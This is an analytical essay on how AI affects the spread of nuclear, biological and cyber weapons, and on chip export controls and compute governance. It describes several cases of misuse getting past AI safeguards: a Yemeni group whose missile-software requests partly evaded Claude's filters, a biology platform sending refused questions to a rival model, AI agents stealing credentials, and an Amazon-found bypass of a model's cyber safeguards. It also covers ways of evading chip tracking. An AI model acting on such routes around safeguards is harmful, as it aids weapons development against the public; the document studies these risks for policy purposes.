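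### Facts, judgment and discoveries

An AI model may supply published facts, which mostly saves its user from having to search for them. This changes little for nuclear weapons, because the three physicists in the Livermore experiment found what they needed in libraries in the 1960s.

Judgment is more valuable than access to papers, because a weapons programme needs someone who knows which papers to read, which to believe, how the pieces fit together and why a test failed. In the *Progressive* case, Hans Bethe doubted that many foreigners could do this, and Ray Kidder replied that a government could simply set up a study group. A good enough model gives people who could never have hired such a group something like its expertise. Kidder's argument still holds for governments, but it is no longer very reassuring about small groups.

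A model may also discover something that isn't in any document, and guarding documents gives no protection against that. A model made such a discovery in cryptography in 2026, and the US government and AI companies have been arguing about how to handle it.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reports that the agency's experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment before. The work required secrecy because Anthropic's staff could not judge whether an answer about weapon design was correct, and an official who told them would be giving away a secret.

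After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about building weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that the company's staff could use. They turned it into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025.

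The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, so neither could share real data with the other. They instead tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

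Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, about 220 would be concerning and only about 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and mostly innocent, so even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its actual traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Another program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

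A filter like this protects only the services that use it, and its refusals can reveal a little information. If a model answers nine questions and refuses the tenth, the user learns that the tenth matters, much as readers of the government's affidavits in 1979 learned that Howard Morland was essentially right.

So far there is little public evidence of anyone trying to use Claude to develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of its seven categories is nuclear weapons. This is mildly reassuring about amateurs but less so about states, because a state with a secret programme would be foolish to discuss it with an American company.

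### Is fissile material still the main barrier?

In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke et al., 2026), published afterwards in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that AI may eventually help countries overcome bottlenecks in developing nuclear weapons. It also cited the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that several leading companies had restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. That finding did not cover nuclear weapons, which a novice would need much more than advice to build.

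Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, still treat fissile material as the bottleneck that has mattered most. In their account, inspectors and intelligence agencies kept the odds of a secret bomb low because the material is hard to get and the plants that make it are hard to hide. Designing and assembling the weapon is much harder to detect, since a team can do it in a small laboratory.

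Their worry is that AI could make the plants easier to build and hide. A model might advise on running centrifuges or modelling a reactor, and 3D printing might produce parts that a country would otherwise have to import. They describe the contest with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a country's ability to conceal a programme at time t, and D is the ability of everyone else to detect it. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P minus D, begins at −30, with detection well ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first, because companies improve AI for commercial reasons. D rises in steps, because inspectors tend to get new powers after a crisis, as they did after Iraq. If the index becomes positive, a government has more reason to think it could build a bomb in secret.

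Allison and Herzog call this a way of organising the problem, not a forecast. The starting values are assumptions, so the model cannot show whether or when the curves will cross. The assumption that detection improves only in steps is open to doubt, because AI can also help with satellite images and trade records. In 2023, the US State Department's advisers already expected AI to improve the detection of nuclear programmes while lowering the barriers to biological and chemical weapons, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023).

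Help with designing a bomb would save a country very little, since the figures from the Livermore experiment suggest that design takes far fewer resources than making plutonium. Help with making the material could matter more. A capable model could give a country like Libya, which had centrifuge parts but too few engineers, some idea of why its machines were failing. It could not supply skilled workers, and a country with Libya's institutions might struggle to follow good advice. Countries with a decent engineering industry would gain less, since Kemp's history suggests that they could develop a simple centrifuge without such help.

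AI could also remove some of the warning signs of a weapons program. Spies followed Libya's purchases through Khan's network, but if a country gets its advice from a model, they have fewer foreign experts to recruit as informants. A company that provides the model may notice what the country is asking, but outsiders may not find out if the country runs the model on its own computers.

### Can a machine produce Restricted Data?

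Read literally, the born-secret rule would make a correct bomb design Restricted Data as soon as a model generated it, even if the model was trained only on public textbooks. But the courts have never settled how the rule applies to a private citizen's own ideas, so their rulings offer little guidance on a model's output.

The criminal law is also hard to apply to AI systems, because it depends on what the person communicating the data has reason to believe. A company whose model answers millions of questions a day may not know that a particular conversation took place. A prosecutor would probably have a stronger case if officials had already warned the company about that model.

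It is even harder to say whether the model itself could be Restricted Data. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the file contains no written design notes even if the model could produce them. If the law covered the weights, the developer could not lawfully publish them or let engineers without clearances work on them. That would be a drastic restriction on a general-purpose product, and the government would have to test the model in secret to know whether the law applied.

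### A missile programme in Yemen

The clearest public case of AI replacing weapons engineers comes from a group in northern Yemen. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the group had used Claude "in place of human software engineers" to write software that steers and stabilises missiles. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and another set of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

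The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts and passed on what it knew, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the bans could not take them away.

The case is good evidence that a weapons programme will give a model jobs that engineers used to do, but weaker evidence of how well the model did them. Anthropic saw only part of the programme, outsiders cannot check its account, and the failure could have come from the software or the rocket.

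Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, expects more cases like it because AI systems "democratize expertise and capability". Clive Robinson objected in the comments that second-year undergraduates could build a guidance system around a phone, and that university rocket clubs already do similar work. Robinson is probably right about the simplest of the three projects, but an armed group in Yemen cannot easily recruit such students, and this one did not need to because it had Claude.

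Besides the software to steer the rocket, the group needed a rocket body, a motor, propellant, electronics and somewhere to launch. In all four cases in which Anthropic found people developing weapons, they were writing software for hardware they already had and understood.

The software side is improving quickly. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview carried by Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that the models would have been worse at this kind of work a year earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote flight software for a simulated attack drone. The best performer, Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches, but its hit rate over all nine settings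 was only 20%. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, scored 15% on the easy target and 1.6% overall. No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged or taking evasive action. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now".

AI can also help people obtain those materials. In another of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find foreign suppliers and draft paperwork for goods with civil and military uses, while concealing who would receive them. The activity was hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary office work. A model with internet access can help a buyer compile a list of suppliers like the one Khan took from the Netherlands. So AI puts some of the same pressure on material controls as on knowledge controls, although somebody still has to sell the goods and ship them across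 a border.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI, its largest American rival, separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. These discoveries required no missile parts. The companies disclosed them on 5 December 2026 in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the encryption has. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which should also withstand attacks by quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected.

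The US government had known for some time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks back to the summer and adds that Google had reported similar but lesser progress. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, urged organisations to change their encryption. In its notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements can both be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

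The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

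The joint statement does not mention a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They defend the research itself, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

In support, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. In an essay for Fortune that week, she argued for disclosing such discoveries carefully but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her point about other laboratories is a persuasive objection to a pause of several years, but a weaker one to a pause of several months, which may be all the NSA wanted. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China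 could steal the work, and a pause would at least leave less to steal.

The NSA had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before, when universities began studying cryptography in the 1970s. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing such research could violate weapons export laws. The researchers held their conference anyway. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months after a public outcry. Bobby Inman, then the agency's director, wanted the kind of authority over cryptography that the Department of Energy had over atomic secrets, but Congress never gave it to him. In the early 1980s the agency ended up with a voluntary scheme under which researchers could show it their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice.

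In those years the agency was trying to hold back better codes, which would have made foreign messages harder to read. In 2026 it wants everyone to adopt better codes quickly, and the dangerous knowledge is how to break the old ones. That knowledge therefore has to stay secret only until people have switched. OpenAI and Anthropic originally expected to take several years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will be slower, and switching cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

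A voluntary request is also more likely to work now. The academic cryptographers worked at many universities and built their careers on publishing, whereas only a few companies have the strongest AI models, and all of them need the government's goodwill. VandeHei writes that they had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the last step requires scarce hardware, and a government can notice and discourage a very large computation more easily than a mathematician working on paper.

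The findings are still easy to copy. Cryptographers everywhere also now know from the announcement that there is something to find and that AI can find it, much as physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built. The companies named no algorithm, to keep this hint as vague as they could while still persuading people to change their encryption.

### Nuclear, biological and cyber threats by their inputs

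A guide for diplomats from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) says that weapons of mass destruction have traditionally depended on materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. As AI replaces more of the expertise, the difficulty of an attack depends more on the materials and facilities.

| Threat | Main physical inputs | How hard they are to multiply | What defenders can still do |
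|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Fissile material and the plants that make it | Very hard, because each kilogram takes plant time | Guard, count and remove the material |
| Biological weapon | A pathogen, laboratory equipment and ordinary supplies | Easier, because organisms reproduce | Control samples and DNA orders, and prepare vaccines and treatments |
| Cyberattack | Computers and a network connection | Easy | Repair software and replace weak encryption |

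Cyberattacks show what AI can change when expertise is the main obstacle. Anthropic found that criminals, a Russian espionage group and hackers using stolen credentials had each sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One intruder used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Keeping such knowledge secret is no longer much of a defence. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws that attackers exploit, but there is no equivalent repair for a stockpile of plutonium.

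Biology lies between the two. A laboratory has to obtain or make a pathogen, keep it alive, and handle it without infecting staff, which takes equipment and a good deal of tacit knowledge. But a virus can be grown from a tiny sample, so the IAEA's "significant quantity" has no useful counterpart in biology, and inspectors could not rely on weighing what a laboratory holds. Much of the equipment is also common in hospitals and universities.

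Anthropic's five biological cases all involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them meant harm. One spent weeks planning bird flu research with Claude and probably had access to samples of the virus. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical, because its filters had confined this researcher to its weakest models. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research. In a third, a platform for biologists used a competitor's model for the questions that Claude would refuse, which shows a weakness in any single company's filter.

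These scientists already had training and laboratories, so the cases are little evidence of what AI could do for a beginner. Experts at a meeting organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that tacit knowledge in laboratory work makes AI's contribution hard to measure. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defence before the danger becomes undeniable. Several layers seem right for biology because each is weaker than control of fissile material. A supplier can refuse a suspicious DNA order and a model can refuse a suspicious question, but either may miss one, and a single successful attempt could cause serious harm.

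Even a cyberattack depends on physical hardware when AI carries it out, because the models run on specialised chips. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's report did not need their own chips. They stole a victim's key to a commercial AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, with the models running in someone else's data centre.

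## Are AI chips like fissile material?

The hackers who ran AI models on a stolen key had no chips of their own, but the models still needed a data centre full of them. Training a leading model takes even more, typically tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. Many researchers therefore see **compute**, the processing power used to train and run AI models, as the material governments could control in AI. Chips share several useful properties with plutonium and enriched uranium, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the plutonium needed for a given bomb design stays the same.

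### Why chips look controllable

Much of the later work builds on an argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and no government can count or withhold it afterwards. A chip is a physical object with limited capacity, and two companies can't use the same capacity at once.

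Large-scale training is also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres in the largest class, those with a power capacity above 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. Inspectors could count the chips inside and look up how fast each one is. A chip's owner can refuse to sell it, or cut off a customer who rents it. Fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so rules could exempt phones and laptops.

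### From a design to a data centre

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them. They send their designs to a factory, usually one owned by the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which prints the circuits onto discs of silicon in many layers. The finest layers require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. TSMC or a partner then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and other manufacturers build the chips into servers. Most of the servers go to data centres run by a few large cloud companies, which use the computing power themselves or rent it out.

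Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips in the early 2020s, but its share has probably fallen since, because Google, Amazon and several Chinese companies now design AI chips too. The factories are harder to replace. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as makers of the most advanced processors, though its evidence is from 2023.

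Nuclear suppliers never formed a bottleneck this tight. According to Sastry and colleagues, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. When one firm turned A. Q. Khan down, he could try another, but chipmakers have no alternative to ASML.

### A chip is more like a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both processes are long and expensive and have civil and military uses. But they point out that chips carry out the process, and data goes through it. On that reading, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and the trained model to the enriched uranium.

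A bomb contains its plutonium, so a government that recovers the plutonium also prevents the bomb. A trained model, however, is a file that its owner can copy and move, so seizing the chips that trained it does not remove it. Controls on chips can therefore be most effective before and during training, and again later, when someone wants to run many copies of the model at once.

Researchers disagree about how much AI governance can learn from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from that history. Some researchers want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's 1946 proposal for international ownership. Others think an "IAEA for AI" would fail because software is hard to inspect, private companies lead the field, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Baker, who studied nuclear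 verification, is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to one that nuclear inspectors have already handled if they focus on hardware and start preparing early.

Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is instructive. That is fair, but the review included only studies that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations from it. Researchers who consider the comparison a waste of time are unlikely to have written such a study, so the 43 studies probably make the comparison look more useful than researchers across the field would consider it.

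### Plutonium and chips compared

Chips look controllable on the first two of the four questions about control, because people cannot copy them cheaply and they are hard to make. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, roughly a thousand times Kemp's estimate for a small centrifuge plant. But the existing factories make millions of AI chips a year, and their owners want to sell them. Governments could remove HEU from many research reactors because the reactors could run on other fuel. Nearly all AI chip customers are ordinary businesses, so nobody could remove the chips from civilian life in the same way.

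Inspectors can easily count the chips in a declared data centre, but counting them anywhere else is difficult. Chips emit no radiation, so a port detector that might catch plutonium would miss a crate of processors. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 needs around 140 megawatts and a building large enough to show up in satellite pictures. A thousand chips would need only 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary warehouse. A centrifuge plant is hard to find for much the same reason.

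Chips are also harder to control than plutonium in one respect, because people can use them remotely, whereas a thief has to take plutonium out of the vault to use it. A company in one country can train a model on chips it rents in another without sending anything through customs.

Chips are in some ways easier to take back than plutonium. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. Chips also lose their value sooner. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material from the 1960s is still usable in weapons, whereas companies usually write off AI servers over five or six years. A country that cannot buy new chips falls behind even if nobody recovers its old ones.

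### Export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its policy has changed direction repeatedly since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted the sales that the rules still allowed. Three months later it let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule under which it would consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case.

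From December 2025 through May 2026, the department licensed the export of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The sellers had asked to export 3.4 million. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Governments that treat plutonium as dangerous do not license its sale to companies they link to a rival's military.

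However, approved chips are not always sold, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them although it still had permission. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, which is roughly a ninth of the number approved but still enough for one very large training cluster.

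Exporting the best chips, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China requires a licence, which the US government does not normally grant. One way Chinese companies have got round this is by buying through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers need a licence for any customer whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the customer itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without a licence, though officials disputed that the gap existed.

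The other way was to rent chips remotely. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes a rule, issued in mid-November, meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Sellers also face extra licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. The rule relies on data-centre operators to find out who their customers really are, but a customer can hide behind a front company or split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

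Smuggling is harder to measure, and nobody has published a reliable count of diverted chips. The United States is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports one smuggling allegation involving $2 billion, which would buy about 80,000 chips at the same assumed price. Given that figure, an earlier judgment quoted by Ansari, that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant", now looks optimistic.

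China is also making more of its own chips. Mills reports that Chinese chipmakers had 41% of the country's market for AI server chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Market share is a poor measure of chip quality, which experts disagree about. Some experts Ansari cites think China is generations behind in the machines that print circuits, while others think its recent chips are close to recent Western designs. Ansari also describes a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls push a rival to build its own industry faster and very loose ones are easy to evade. The Soviet Union responded to being shut out of the Congo's uranium ore by prospecting at home.

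Congress wants stricter rules. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The defence bill had not yet passed. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track their advanced chips (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

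### Tracking every chip

The best-known plan for tracking AI chips is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". The paper's main idea is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them. The chip controls are meant to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting large amounts of compute.

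Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, a seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any later transfer. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. Owners who retired chips would have to let officials verify it, so that nobody could quietly resell them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to reveal undeclared data centres easily, which is probably right for the largest ones but not for a thousand chips in a warehouse.

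They also hope China will guard its own chips for the same reason that Russia guards its plutonium, since neither country gains if terrorists get hold of them. This is reasonable in principle, but American controls currently aim mainly at China, and a government is unlikely to see a system that holds it back as a shared safety measure. One of the studies in Hatz's review draws this lesson from the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

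Unlike uranium, a chip can help verify its own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within five thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key. A slow reply does not by itself prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

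Ansari rated 20 such hardware measures by how close they are to working. The location check is among the more practical. Several dozen servers could run it, and a study Ansari cites estimates that it would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Governments can already inspect data centres, use cloud companies' billing records and monitor electricity use.

The measures a treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter inside each chip could count the chip's calculations, and inspectors could use the totals to check that nobody had exceeded an agreed limit. Developing these meters is estimated to take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips another four years. If work had started when Ansari was writing in April 2026, the meters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. By then, China may be making its own competitive chips without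 meters.

Chips are also hard to secure, because the owner possesses them and can attack them with laboratory tools. Ansari argues that they do not have to be tamper-proof. As with the IAEA's seals, it may be enough if tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. The political problem may be harder. Some designs would let a regulator switch off chips remotely, a power the IAEA has never had over a reactor. Few governments would want to depend on chips that Washington could disable.

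### The falling cost of a given ability

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the compute used to develop a model to the fissile material in a bomb, which influences the size of the explosion. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute developers use and their models' scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes better models, but it does not mean that reaching a given score will always take the same amount of compute.

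Better bomb designs can use somewhat less plutonium, but there is a physical minimum. The IAEA has used the same significant quantity of 8 kg since the 1970s. AI developers keep finding ways to get more from each calculation, and nobody knows how little computation they could eventually need.

Some of this progress makes trained models cheaper to run, and some makes new ones cheaper to train. Sastry and colleagues note that by 2023 an image generator could run on a phone, though slowly.

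The cost of running a model helps show how many people can afford to use its abilities. It does not show how much compute a group would need to train such a model from scratch, which matters more to a government trying to keep a rival from building its own.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. The plausible range for the halving time is wide, from five to fourteen months. They measured performance by how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

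### How long a compute barrier lasts

Suppose a company trains a model with a worrying new ability on 100,000 chips. A group that wants the same ability has 1,000 chips of the same kind and cannot get more. It needs the required compute to fall 100-fold, which takes between six and seven halvings. At eight months per halving, the wait is about four and a half years.

| Chips the group has | Wait if the need halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
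|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 50,000 | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |

A group with a hundredth of the AI chips it needs can reach its goal in four years without getting more, but a group with a hundredth of the plutonium it needs has to get the rest, however long it waits.

The table assumes that the group learns each improvement as soon as anyone makes it. In practice the leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so the real wait could be longer. But progress may have sped up since 2023. If the halving time is now four months, the group with 1,000 chips waits only about two years and three months.

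The table also gives a rough estimate of what enforcement achieves. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, smugglers who increase the group's stock from 1,000 chips to 10,000 save it more than two years. By the end of an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, the compute needed would have fallen almost fivefold. So the controls are worth enforcing, but they cause a delay of years rather than the decades that control of plutonium has often achieved.

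Legal thresholds become outdated in the same way. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then three years later a developer could match a model that had just crossed that line with about 4% of the compute, far below the threshold. The EU can update the number but has no automatic formula for doing so.

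Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by today's standards, using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. If this works for much larger models, inspectors will have no single large building to look for.

### Why the newest abilities stay scarce

The companies with the most chips can also use every improvement in efficiency to train a better model, while a small group uses it to catch up with an old one. The compute used to train leading models is also growing, doubling about every six months according to Ansari. If that continued for the four and a half years in the example, the leaders would be using over 400 times as much compute as today by the time the small group matched today's model.

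The growth in training compute may not continue. Sastry and colleagues calculated that if trends at the time held, one leading training run would cost about 2.2% of American GDP by 2032, comparable to the yearly cost of the Apollo programme. But even if growth slows, the leading developers will probably reach new abilities first, and a new ability will usually require more compute than most groups can get.

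Running a model takes compute too. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer on each problem, and an organisation needs many chips to run thousands of copies at once. With only a few chips, a group that gets hold of a strong model can ask it questions but cannot use it on the scale of a large company or a government.

So controls on compute can keep a rival behind, but they can't keep an ability out of reach permanently. How much this helps depends on the danger. In a contest between hackers and defenders, a two-year lead is valuable because the defenders get the stronger models first. But a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when better models exist elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls may only delay the spread of an ability, and they want governments to use the time to prepare. For biology, that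 would mean having vaccines, treatments and checks on DNA orders ready before a thousand chips are enough for such a model.

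## Can trained AI models and training methods be kept from spreading?

A group with 1,000 chips may have to wait years to train a model as good as today's best, but it could use someone else's model sooner. It could steal the model file, download a model that a company has published, or send questions to one on its owner's servers. It could also learn the owner's training methods or hire the people who developed them. Writers on AI policy often call all of these "proliferation", although some are much easier to stop than others.

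### Weights, access, methods and skill

Most users of an AI model send requests to its owner's data centre and get answers back. They never receive the model's weights, the file that anyone with enough chips can run. To produce the weights, a company needs training methods, some of which would fit on a page, and researchers with the skill to make those methods work.

| What can spread | Is it cheap to copy? | Is it hard to make? | Can anyone see and count it? | Can the owner take it back? |
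|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Yes, the first time | Only while they stay on the owner's servers | No |
| Access through the owner's servers | No, each use takes up the owner's chips | Yes, it needs weights and a data centre | Yes, the owner can log every request | Yes, except for answers already given |
| Training methods | Yes, once someone has written them down | Hard to discover, easier to reuse | Hardly at all | No |
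| Skill of research staff | No, people take years to learn it | Yes | One can count the people but not what they know | No |

Training a model is expensive, but a company pays for it only once because the weights are easy to copy. Fissile material can't be copied, so every additional kilogram of plutonium takes more reactor time. The Chinese open-weight model Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights, judging by its full name. At one byte each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive and takes a little over five hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. About 17 Nvidia H200 chips have enough memory to hold the weights, so a group with 1,000 of these chips could run dozens of copies.

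The American bomb design of 1945 was as easy to copy as an AI model's weights, but Soviet scientists who copied it still had to make the plutonium. Someone who steals weights needs only enough chips to run them, and can rent those.

Access is the easiest of the four to control, because the owner keeps the weights and can cut off users. The US government tested this in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

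On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including separate programs that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people.

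On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

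The government was worried about a way round Fable's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. He said the weakness made a cyber weapon operable.

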